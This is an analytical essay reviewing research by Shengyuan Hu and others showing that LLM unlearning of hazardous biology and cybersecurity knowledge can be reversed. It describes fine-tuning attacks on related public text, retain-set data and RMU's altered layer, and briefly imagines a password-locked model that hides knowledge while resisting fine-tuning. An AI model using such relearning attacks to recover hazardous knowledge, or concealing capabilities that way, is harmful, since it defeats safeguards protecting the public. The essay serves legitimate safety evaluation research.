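# Shengyuan Hu's argument that LLM unlearning obfuscates hazardous knowledge instead of removing it

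## What Hu and co-authors claim about unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Shengyuan Hu and three co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University argue that the usual methods for large language models hide the material instead of removing it. A little further training on harmless, related text brings much of it back, even when that text does not contain the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2025), a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR, gives the example of a model that had unlearned knowledge about biological weapons and produced it again after training on public medical articles.

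Hu earned a doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon under Virginia Smith, a co-author of the paper, and is now a research scientist at Meta. Hu works mainly on memorization in large models and on synthetic data, and has made the argument about unlearning in co-written papers.

### Why remove knowledge at all

Ken Liu's essay *Machine Unlearning in 2024* traces the first unlearning research to a European privacy rule, written without machine learning in mind, that gives people a right to have a company delete their data. Deleting data from a neural network is harder than dropping a link from a search engine's index, because the network spreads what it has learned over billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and has no entry to delete.

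Safety researchers took up the same idea for a different purpose. A model trained on much of the web picks up some biology, chemistry and hacking that could help a person do great harm. The usual remedy is to train the model to refuse dangerous questions. But a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and people can get at it with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the refusal) or fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, cites Qi and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning on innocuous data can damage safety training. If a model had really lost the knowledge, neither method could recover it. So if Hu's group is right, current unlearning methods have the same weakness that made refusal training look inadequate.

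The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. It is called a proxy because it tests hazardous knowledge indirectly. To avoid publishing a manual, Li and colleagues wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. An unlearning method does well if accuracy on WMDP drops towards guessing while scores on general tests, such as the academic exam MMLU, stay the same.

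### Retraining and its imitations

The one sure way to make a model forget a set of documents is to train a new model from scratch without them. In *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) call comparison with such a model the gold standard. They explain that hardly anyone makes this comparison for large language models because retraining costs too much and outsiders often cannot get the training data. The comparison is even harder for hazardous knowledge, because nobody has a complete list of the documents a model learned it from.

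Approximate unlearning is a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. A developer trains the finished model a little further, aiming to make it behave roughly as the retrained model would. This training uses a forget set, which holds the material to remove, and often a retain set, which holds material to keep.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers a loss, $\ell(x, w)$, which is high when a model with weights $w$ predicts a text $x$ badly. Gradient ascent flips the sign. Over a forget set $D_u$ it minimizes

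$$L_{GA}(w) = -\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{x \in D_u} \ell(x, w),$$

so the model gets steadily worse at predicting the forget set. The formula has no floor, and a long run can wreck the model's other abilities too. A common variant, gradient difference, adds the ordinary loss on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as a collection of answers to avoid. It compares the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set text with the probability that the model gave it before unlearning, and penalizes a high ratio of the first to the second. The penalty fades as the ratio falls towards zero, so NPO pushes the probability down less once the text has become unlikely, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing it down.

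Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from the WMDP paper, changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes on. It usually picks one layer and trains the model so that the activations there look like scaled random noise on hazardous text and stay close to their original values on retain-set text.

According to Hu and colleagues, unlearning methods that work on output probabilities make each word of a forget-set text less likely given the words before it, but nothing in the loss breaks the associations between one part of the text and another. A model that regains the beginning may therefore regain the rest. In that case, the method has obfuscated the information, leaving it in the weights but making it harder to get out, rather than removing it.

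### The attacker

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can do this on their own machines. If the developer keeps the weights private but sells fine-tuning as a service, the attacker can upload a dataset and then query the resulting model. In both cases, the attacker has neither the original model nor the full forget set.

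The test is interesting only with both limits. An attacker who had the original model would have no reason to use the unlearned one. Attackers sometimes do have the original, because a company cannot recall weights it has already released. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024), which Hu also co-wrote, argues that unlearning for privacy may be moot once an earlier version of the model is public.

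Hu and colleagues object that earlier relearning studies generally fine-tuned on the forget data itself. An attacker with the full forget set could teach the model the material again, so success would show little about what unlearning had left behind. They therefore require that the attacker's text contain no direct answer to any test question. It may be a part of the forget set that omits the tested facts, or public writing on the general subject. They then put the same questions to the original model, the unlearned model and the model fine-tuned on the attacker's text. If only the unlearned model answers badly, they conclude that the fine-tuning revived old knowledge.

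Hu and co-authors call this "benign relearning" in the 2025 version. "Benign" describes the text, not the attacker, who may have harmful aims. Such text is also hard to screen out, since a company checking customers' fine-tuning data for weapons content would find little to object to in a general article about influenza.

### What the authors assert

Hu and colleagues use their strongest wording in the 2025 abstract, where they write that current approximate methods "simply suppress the model outputs and fail to robustly forget target knowledge". Their practical advice in the body of the paper is milder. They recommend extra caution with fine-tuning-based unlearning when the goal is to limit a model's ability to generate harmful or sensitive text, and they ask researchers to look for methods beyond approximate, gradient-based optimization. They also warn that testing only the unlearned model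 "may give a false sense of unlearning quality", because a model that fails every question can pass after an hour of extra training.

Hu and co-authors do not make all three of the different claims a reader could take from this: that the knowledge is still in the weights, that unlearning fails against anyone who can fine-tune, and that unlearning is useless for safety.

Hu and co-authors assert that knowledge stays in the weights. In their conclusion they write that many of the methods "are not able to truly remove memorized information". They infer this from the model's behaviour, without locating the facts inside the network. They reason that text without the answers could not have taught the model the answers, so it must have kept them. The abstract makes the claim about "current approximate unlearning methods" without exception, while the conclusion refers to "many optimization-based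 unlearning heuristics", which fits the experiments better. The word "robustly" in the abstract also qualifies the claim, because forgetting that does not survive light retraining is not robust, even if some details are lost.

Hu and co-authors claim that unlearned models are susceptible to fine-tuning attacks. They found the attack surprisingly effective across several methods and benchmarks, but they don't claim that it always works. Their results vary with the unlearning method, the depth of unlearning and how the answers are scored. Against RMU, for instance, the plain attack restored multiple-choice accuracy far better than it restored written answers.

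Hu and co-authors call unlearning "a promising approach" in the first sentence of their abstract, and their recommendations are for people who intend to keep building it. They never say it is useless for safety. A method that stops casual users from getting hazardous answers could be worth having even if a determined person with fine-tuning access can undo it. They don't estimate how much that protection is worth, and someone who wants to dismiss unlearning altogether would need an argument from outside the paper.

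Hu and co-authors also concede two limits. First, their attack changes the model's weights but not the prompt, so a filter that blocks dangerous prompts would be a simple defence, and the attacker might then need a jailbreak as well. They did not test that combination. This limit matters for a company that serves its model over the internet and runs its own filters, but it matters very little for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it without a filter. Second, they say that the field moves fast and their results may not extend to every unlearning method and benchmark. Their main experiments used models of at most about eight billion parameters, which was small even by the standards of 2024.

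### How the wording hardened

The paper first circulated in June 2024, and its framing changed over the following year. In the version listed for ICML 2024, *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, Hu, Fu and colleagues described a vulnerability in which a small and perhaps loosely related dataset can reverse the effects of unlearning. That abstract didn't mention bioweapons or suppression. A later 2024 preprint, with "LLMs" in place of "Models" in the title, added the example of the medical articles and another about the Harry Potter books. The ICLR version added "Unlearning or Obfuscating?" to the start of the title, replaced "targeted" with "benign", and ended the abstract with the new sentence about suppression.

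The earlier abstracts report what an attacker can do, and the last one also offers an explanation of why the attack works. The body of the later 2024 preprint does not use the word "obfuscation", but its conclusion already contains the sentence about failing to truly remove memorized information and the warning about a false sense of unlearning quality. The ICLR version moved this idea to the front of the paper and called it obfuscation.

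### Doubts about the benchmarks

Hu's group had other reasons, unrelated to fine-tuning, to distrust reports of successful unlearning. In the guardrail paper, Thaker and colleagues tested how well a developer could score on unlearning benchmarks without changing the weights, using only instructions added to the prompt or filters placed before or after the model. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, a plain search for the forgotten authors' names blocked at least 92% of the questions that the model should no longer answer and none of the others. On WMDP the results were mixed. A filter lowered biology accuracy from 63.7% to 47.5%, while RMU lowered it to 31.2%. In chemistry, the filter lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3%, while RMU left it unchanged.

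Thaker and colleagues admit that guardrails leave the data in the model. They assume "honest but curious" users, who reach the model only through an interface and ask ordinary questions rather than attack it. For such users, a filter may be all a developer needs. But if a model with every fact intact can score nearly as well on the benchmarks as an unlearned one, a good score cannot establish that the facts are gone. Hu's relearning attack supports the same conclusion by showing what happens when users have more power than the benchmarks allow for.

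In their position paper, Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% judged success by separate sets of forget and retain questions. They conclude that such benchmarks are of limited use at best and "actively misleading in the worst case". In one experiment they took harmless exam questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP unlearning data, leaving the right answer unchanged. A model that had gone through RMU lost 28% of its accuracy across the exam, while the original model generally did a little better than before. A simple loss of knowledge does not easily explain this, because a student who had never studied virology could still answer a question about plant cells with a virus among the wrong options. The model seems much more likely to be reacting to a trigger word.

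Another of their cases is ECO, a method that scrambles a question whenever a classifier flags it as hazardous. The header above the harmless test questions typically contained the word "college", the header above the hazardous ones did not, and the classifier relied on this accidental difference. Without the headers, it was right 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Li and colleagues had themselves warned that relying on WMDP alone could create "a false sense of model safety", and Thaker and colleagues list four papers that relied on it alone anyway.

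Hu and co-authors want every unlearning paper to state its threat model, including whether the attacker can fine-tune, and they want more work on exact methods that make real retraining practical. They would also reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data, and call the removal of a whole topic "censorship" or "alignment". By that standard, much of the work on WMDP, including part of Hu's own, is not about unlearning. There is no agreed list of documents to delete, and so no retrained model to compare with, so researchers have to test for removal indirectly, by trying to recover the knowledge.

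## Hu's experiments with related public text

Hu and colleagues used the hazardous questions in WMDP to test whether unlearned knowledge would come back. They unlearned collections of biosecurity and cybersecurity text from two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, using each of five methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, KL minimization, and SCRUB. The last two also keep the model close to its original predictions on the retain set. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on harmless text about related subjects and asked the questions again.

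Hu and colleagues chose 15 WMDP questions that the unlearned model could no longer answer, and had GPT-4 write harmless general background on the subjects each question mentioned, such as viruses, proteins and software. They told GPT-4 to leave out the answer, then used it again to find and remove any passage that answered the question anyway.

Hu's team drew 70 WMDP questions at random, 30 on cybersecurity and 40 on biology. They removed the answer options so that the model had to write its own answers, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for relevance and accuracy. The average score was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. Scores returned close to their original level on both models, and the attacker needed only ordinary fine-tuning, whichever unlearning method the developer had used.

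Hu and colleagues don't say which model scored 1.27 and 6.2. If it was Zephyr, which scored 5.92 before unlearning, the relearned model did slightly better than the original.

Some of the 15 questions used to generate the training text seem to be among the 70 in the test, because Hu and colleagues write that they gave GPT-4 "evaluation questions" to work from. They don't say how many overlap. But even if all 15 were in the test, and the score for each answer rose from 1 to 10, the average would rise by less than two points, and it actually rose by almost five.

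They also tried unlearning with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The table gives Zephyr's written-answer scores for those runs and for RMU, which they tested separately. The original model scored 5.92.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (LoRA) | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference (LoRA) | 1.09 | 5.2 |
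| NPO (LoRA) | 1 | 5.08 |
| RMU | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| RMU, attacker knows the altered layer | 1.89 | 4.84 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA makes unlearning easier to reverse. These scores give little support for that conclusion, because the score for gradient ascent recovered to 5.2 with LoRA and 6.2 without it, though the 6.2 may be from the other model.

### The RMU exception

RMU matters more than the other methods here because Li and colleagues designed it for hazardous knowledge. It cut Zephyr's accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice questions from 51.8% to 30.9%, and relearning brought it back to 48.1%. But the written answers hardly recovered. Most were a single token (a word or piece of a word) repeated over and over, much like the unlearned model's answers.

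The two tests can give different results because the model does not write anything in the multiple-choice version. The researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer options and take the highest as its choice. A model can therefore assign the highest probability to the right option and still be unable to write a sentence about it.

A model that picks the right option so often must still have much of the knowledge, so RMU did not remove it. But a person who wanted help with a weapon would need written answers, and the plain attack didn't provide them against RMU. Hu and colleagues raised the written score to 4.84 only with a variant that relied on knowing which layer RMU had altered. An attacker would have to work that out unless the developer published it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they could not effectively get an RMU model to relearn written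 completions without this information.

### Invented authors and Harry Potter

In two other tests, the attacker has a small part of the forget set. The authors in TOFU are fictional, so there is no public writing about them to train on. Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on the whole dataset, used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of the authors, and then fine-tuned it on material that named one book by each. They counted the attack as successful if the model then named another book by the same author. For the Harry Potter test, they took one of the novels, deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", trained an unlearned model on the rest, and asked it questions whose answer is Hermione Granger.

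In both tests the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after deeper unlearning. Longer relearning didn't always help the attack. One model gave the correct answer, Hermione, but answered "Dolores Umbridge" after further training. In one TOFU comparison, success fell from 40% to 20% as relearning continued. So an attacker would have to stop at the right moment, which is hard to recognize without already knowing the answers.

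Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model could recover exact wording. They had Llama-2-7B memorize an excerpt from the fifth Harry Potter book, then measured how closely it completed 15 passages on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.84 after memorizing the excerpt, 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 0.78 after further training on GPT-written facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. With NPO, the score fell to 0.03 and rose to 0.72. With gradient difference, it fell to 0.23 and rose to only 0.53. This result is small, but it is the cleanest in the paper because the wording of a paragraph can't be worked out from a description of its characters.

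### Anthony and Mark

Hu and colleagues argue that facts about Hermione bring back a paragraph they don't contain because unlearning leaves the associations between words in place. They tested this on strings of common first names, such as "James John Robert Michael". In the strings they meant to unlearn, they placed the pair "Anthony Mark" at random positions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B until it could recite all the strings exactly, then made it unlearn the ones with the pair until it never produced "Anthony Mark". Finally, they cut each of those strings off at "Anthony", so that the new training text did not contain "Mark", and fine-tuned the model on the shortened strings.

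The model became more likely to write "Anthony", as one would expect after training on it. It also became more likely to write "Mark" after "Anthony", although it had not seen "Mark" since the unlearning. How often the pair returned in 100 trials depended on how many times it had appeared in the original strings and on how long the relearning lasted:

| Length of relearning | 1 appearance | 3 appearances | 5 appearances | 7 appearances |
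|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Medium | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| Long | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Hu and colleagues treat the number of appearances as a measure of how strongly the model associates the two names. They argue that an article about influenza works like "Anthony" because the model learned basic and dangerous facts about the virus together, so training on the basic ones restores the dangerous ones.

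The experiment fits that account, but a pair that appears seven times may also come back because repetition helped the model learn it better, regardless of its link to the training text. When the pair had appeared only once, no amount of relearning the researchers tried brought it back. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, a detail from a single obscure document might not return even when textbook virology does, and an average over 70 questions would not reveal the difference.

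They ran a comparable test on WMDP, using gradient ascent to unlearn, then fine-tuning the model on different texts and scoring its multiple-choice answers. Random guessing would score 25%. The unlearned model scored 24.7%, and training it on gibberish left it at 25.1%. Training on related background text raised the score to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German. Whether fine-tuning restores the answers therefore depends on what is in the text. The German text produced most of the gain that the English text did, even though it shares few words with the questions.

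### Could the text have taught the answers?

The argument for obfuscation depends on a model being unable to learn the answers from the attacker's text alone. Hu and colleagues checked this for TOFU, the verbatim Harry Potter passages and the name strings by fine-tuning a base model that had not gone through the memorization step on only the relearning text. It named none of the missing books and never produced "Anthony Mark". On the Harry Potter passages it scored 0.14, the same as without the extra training. Since the model learned nothing useful from the text, the recovered material must have come from the unlearned model.

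NPO had pushed the score down to 0.03, but that 0.14 shows that a model that had never memorized the excerpt would score higher. So even before the attack, the unlearned model did not behave like one that had never learned the text.

They report no such control for WMDP, the test that matters most for safety. One would have been hard to run. Fine-tuning adds the invented authors and strings of names to a model, so the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the control. Zephyr and Llama learned biology during pretraining, so a control would require training a new model without that material. The Hermione test also lacks a control, and any base model trained on text about Harry Potter would be a poor one.

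On WMDP, the argument therefore depends on the filter, which used GPT-4 to check text that GPT-4 had written. The filter compares a text with one question at a time, so a passage written for one question could answer another unless Hu and colleagues checked every text against every question. A text can also help without stating the answer. Several biology questions concern vaccines or the use of viruses against cancer, and a student who had read general background on these topics would find it easier to rule out wrong options or write a sensible response.

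Still, the model probably already had most of the knowledge it regained. The text gave background on only 15 of the benchmark's thousands of questions, yet training on it almost doubled multiple-choice accuracy. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger later ran a stricter test, using training facts chosen to carry as little information as possible about the tested ones.

### Knowledge or fluency

Some of the improvement in the written scores may reflect a recovered ability to write rather than recovered knowledge, since the unlearned models often produced gibberish. On a question about smart-home security, an unlearned model repeated the fragment "'ve" to the end of its answer and scored 1. After relearning, it scored 6 with what reads like the opening of a school essay, listing smart devices and warning in general terms about criminals. A writer with no special knowledge of security could have produced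 it. The original model gave a more specific answer and scored 7.

GPT-4 did not give high scores for fluency alone. One relearned model's answer about viral genetics was long and readable but irrelevant, and it scored 1. Another answer correctly explained the purpose of an enzyme in a herpes virus and scored 9, two points more than the original model's answer. The multiple-choice results are also hard to attribute to fluency, since that test requires no writing.

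But the RMU results show that the written score depends on more than knowledge. The variant that used the altered layer raised the written score from 2.24 to 4.84, even though multiple-choice accuracy, one measure of knowledge, was lower than after plain relearning (40.3% against 48.1%).

In the first version of the paper, Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell only from 7.33 to 7.07 after unlearning. But the damage can be concentrated around the unlearned subject. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured this for RMU on Llama-3.1-8B using perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. Perplexity rose roughly ten-thousandfold on the hazardous text and a hundredfold on harmless text from the same fields, and didn't change on general text. If unlearning damages a model's ability to handle ordinary biology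 text, training on such text would be a natural way to repair it. Related text could therefore raise the scores by reviving dangerous facts or by repairing that ability, and probably does some of both.

The problem also arises outside Hu's experiments. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues argue that methods which lower the probability of particular tokens disrupt the words that follow and damage coherence, and that the usual metrics give too little weight to fluency and relevance. Gibberish is a weak control for this because training on it would not repair a model's prose. Readable text on a different subject would be a better control.

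### BLUR

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) ran a test along those lines with BLUR, a benchmark released in June 2025 for cases where the material to forget overlaps with the material to keep. One part combines a forget-set question and an ordinary question in a single prompt, and unlearned models answer the ordinary question much worse there than when it stands alone. Another part supplies relearning texts that vary in how closely they relate to the unlearned subject. For WMDP, the most closely related is the GPT-written background from the earlier experiments, followed by general college biology and then Lorem ipsum, the pseudo-Latin that designers use as filler.

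The scores below, for Zephyr, measure how much of the original model's answer the new answer repeats, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Unlearned | Related background | College biology | Lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

More closely related text raised the scores more with every method, as the correlation account predicts. But Lorem ipsum filler, which contains no biology, also raised them, and with NPO it produced more than a third of the gain from the related background text. It is hard to see how filler could prompt the model to recall dangerous knowledge. A likelier explanation is that almost any further training makes the model's output less garbled, and readable answers share more words with the original ones.

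The perplexity figures in the BLUR paper also support this. Hu and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity under the original model, where a lower score means more natural text. The original model's own answers to the hazardous questions scored 1.5. Answers scored 229 after gradient ascent, 217 after NPO and 3.3 after SCRUB. SCRUB left the model the most fluent and also had the least to gain from relearning. Three methods are too few to be conclusive, and SCRUB may simply have suppressed less knowledge.

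The BLUR scores are a rougher guide than the earlier ones in some respects. A model scores higher for repeating the original model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The WMDP questions cover biology and chemistry, but the unlearning text covered biology and cybersecurity, so the chemistry questions test knowledge that nobody had tried to remove. The relearning tests also leave out RMU, the unlearning method on which the earlier attack did worst.

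On RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people, the relevance of the relearning text mattered much less. Text about car brands did nearly as well as text about films and celebrities, and slightly better with NPO. Relearning on lorem ipsum lowered the score for all three unlearning methods, although Hu and colleagues write that relearning improved the score for every dataset and method.

The ordering may also partly reflect the amount of training. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that the three sets of text differ in size, so one pass through each gives the model a different number of updates. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. They attribute recovery to similar sentence forms instead of shared subject matter. That would undercut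 Hu's account of which texts work, but unlearned models would still be recovering answers that were not in the text used to retrain them.

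## Four other studies that test whether knowledge was removed

Four other studies from 2024 and early 2025 tried to recover unlearned knowledge from language models. They differ most in what data the attacker trains the model on, which affects how well each study can rule out that the model relearned the answers from that data.

### Training on the books themselves

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al.) came out in February 2024, four months before Hu's paper first circulated. It examined a single model, "Who's Harry Potter", which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had made by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Harry Potter text with the names and terms of the series replaced by generic words. The study scored the model on "Familiarity", GPT-4's rating of how well a model continues passages about Harry Potter. Unlearning had lowered this score by 77%.

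Lynch and colleagues suspected that this measure favored the method. A model needs the books' special vocabulary to score high on Familiarity, and Eldan and Russinovich had trained theirs to avoid it. So Lynch and colleagues ran eight further tests, and in four of them they tried to raise Familiarity. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian raised it little, jailbreaks raised it modestly, and putting a summary or a few opening lines of the first book in the prompt also raised it. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, taken from the first three books, and its Familiarity came close to the original model's.

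They also tested for knowledge that Familiarity might miss, and for side effects. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions and nearly as well on questions with two options. Probes, which are small classifiers that predict an answer from a model's activations, worked equally well on both models when the questions were easy. The unlearned model also scored lower on Familiarity for related subjects, such as English mythology and the making of the films. But unlearning lowered Familiarity more than telling the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter.

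Hu and colleagues object that the excerpts could contain the answers to some of the test prompts. A model that has just trained on three of the novels can complete a sentence about who Harry's friends are, even if it had forgotten them. The objection is fair, but it applies to only one of the eight tests. The trivia test, for example, involved no further training, so the model could not have relearned the answers.

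The trivia result also differs from the failure that Hu's group reported, where answers came back only after further training. "Who's Harry Potter" could answer trivia all along, because unlearning had changed how it continued stories but barely changed how it answered questions. Lynch and colleagues still saw a sign of robust unlearning, because the model stayed less familiar with the books than the original in every comparison, even after both had trained on the same excerpts.

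### Ten examples of ordinary biology

Łucki, Wei and colleagues studied the unlearning of hazardous knowledge in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (September 2024). They count unlearning as unsuccessful if an attacker can recover significant accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data that carries little or no information about the answers. They tested three altered versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU model, one they had trained with NPO, and one they had trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of safety training, to refuse hazardous questions.

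The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. RMU lowered this to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set brought it back to 61.6%. The same fine-tuning raised the NPO model from 29.5% to 52.7% and the refusal model from 27.9% to 57.0%. With a thousand retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully.

WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so the RMU model gained about 400 correct answers from ten examples. Ten examples could hardly contain that many answers, even if the retain set overlapped with the test. Reteaching is therefore a weaker explanation for this result than for Hu's, which depended on a filter to keep the answers out of the training data.

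Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples "unrelated", which is a little strong. The biology retain set consists of general biology papers, much like the harmless text in Hu's attack. For the NPO and refusal models, Łucki and colleagues also turned the papers into multiple-choice questions, the same format as the test. Some of the recovery in those two models may come from practice at answering such questions, though that would still mean the models had kept the answers.

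Their main conclusion is that unlearning has the same weakness as the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. NPO was a partial exception, since it generally resisted their attacks better than RMU or refusal training, and they write that it "shows signs of deep unlearning". But it also reduced the model's general knowledge more than RMU did, lowering its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, and training on a thousand harmless examples was enough to undo it. They also recovered much of the lost accuracy on hazardous questions with attacks that changed only the prompts or the activations, which cannot add knowledge to a model.

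The results on cybersecurity are less informative. The original model answered only 42.6% of those questions correctly, and unlearning lowered the score to 27.7% with RMU and 32.7% with NPO. Small fluctuations matter more when there is so little accuracy to recover. Łucki and colleagues call these results volatile and base their conclusions on biology.

### Facts that reveal nothing about each other

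Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, published the following month, began by defining removal with an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights after unlearning should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training.

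Let $Y$ be the correct answer, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning process. Unlearning fully removes the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, a person who could inspect every unlearned weight would be no better at guessing the answer than a person who had never seen the model. By this standard a model that always avoids the right year has not lost it, since its weights still depend on which year is right. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

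Nobody can measure this quantity directly, because it would require training models on alternative histories. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, unlearn all of them, and split them at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$. An attacker who sees only $T$ fine-tunes the unlearned model on it, and the model is then tested on $V$. This training should recover the facts in $V$ if unlearning only made the model suppress a whole class of facts, but not if unlearning removed them.

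They used three sets of facts that Llama-3-8B had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and a reduced version of WMDP. They split the MMLU questions by subject, so that the attacker never trained the model on the subject being tested. For WMDP they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. In each run the attacker trained the model on 628 of these questions with their answers and tested it on the other 157.

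A real attacker is unlikely to have four-fifths of the answers already, and Deeb and Roger use the attack mainly to measure whether knowledge was removed. Because the facts are independent, Deeb and Roger can train on hundreds of them without revealing the rest. Hu's group, by contrast, had to keep its training text small and filter it.

They report the outcome as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

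For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested: gradient difference, RMU, and training on statements of every wrong answer to each question. This holds for unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. In one test on the dates of events, harsher unlearning with RMU lowered that accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing, and the attack still recovered much of the unlearned knowledge.

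The recovery rate includes correct guesses, so it can overstate the share of knowledge that survived. Suppose the original model gets 60% of the questions in $V$ right and the unlearned model gets 53% after the attack. The recovery rate is 53/60, or 88%. But each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, for a recovery rate of 42%. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the attack recovered 28 of 35 points, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

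Deeb and Roger also checked that their attack could recover knowledge they knew was still in a model. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the layers that stored the facts did not change. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly restored it to 83%.

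A failed attack would prove less than a successful one, because a model could hide each fact in a different part of its weights, and uncovering some of the facts might then not uncover the others. The method also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which are hard to split into independent pieces.

### Facts planted by fine-tuning

The fourth dataset in the same study gave a different result. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented names and birth years before unlearning them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the model knew nearly all the birth years before unlearning, guessing would produce about that rate, so these two methods may have removed most of the facts.

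To check that the birthdays were independent, Deeb and Roger also ran the attack on a model that had never learned any of them. The model got at most 31.2% of the tested birthdays right. Hu's group had no such control for WMDP, and Deeb and Roger report one only for the birthdays.

In an earlier version of the paper, the attack also recovered the birthdays. A reviewer's question led them to discover that some names appeared twice with different birth years, and the result changed once they fixed this. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and warn that tests on planted facts can make unlearning look more robust than it would be on pretrained knowledge. But they have only one such dataset, and its facts are random as well as planted, so it's not clear which of the two made the difference.

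Hu and colleagues planted much of the material in their TOFU and Harry Potter tests by fine-tuning, and their attack still worked. If planted facts are easier to remove, the attack succeeded under conditions that favoured unlearning, which strengthens the case that unlearning obfuscates pretrained knowledge. For the same reason, the attack's failures would be weaker evidence that unlearning works on pretrained knowledge. Deep unlearning resisted the attack better than light unlearning did on TOFU's invented authors, but it might not do as well on a model's knowledge of virology.

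The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. Hu's group argues that relearning works through associations in the original text. Their attacker trained on one book by an author to recover another book by the same author, while one person's birthday has no connection with anyone else's. But this difference doesn't explain why dates of unrelated historical events came back, so it can't be the full explanation.

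### Removal and resistance to fine-tuning

Making a model harder to fine-tune is a different goal from removing its knowledge, as Roger (2024) explains in a forum post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, and in the discussion below it. If a developer built a model that kept its hazardous knowledge, revealed it only to users with a secret password, and resisted every attempt at fine-tuning, the attack on $T$ and $V$ would fail, and the knowledge would seem to be gone although it was still in the weights. Resistance to fine-tuning could therefore make removal harder to verify. Roger considers strong resistance hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources, and thinks this makes the test usable.

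Removing a fact also does not make a model resistant to relearning it, since anyone can supply the fact again. Roger adds that removal cannot stop a capable model from working out forbidden information itself or using permitted knowledge to cause harm.

One reader objected that the test might be too strict. Perhaps perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter would leave a hole in the shape of the missing knowledge, and a little related text would let the model fill it in. Roger replied that a hole so easily turned back into the books would not be safe, because a person misusing the model could exploit it too. For example, if unlearning replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could reverse the answers. The formal definition supports this reply, since weights that hold the opposite of every fact still carry full information about the facts.

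### Eight methods under eleven attacks

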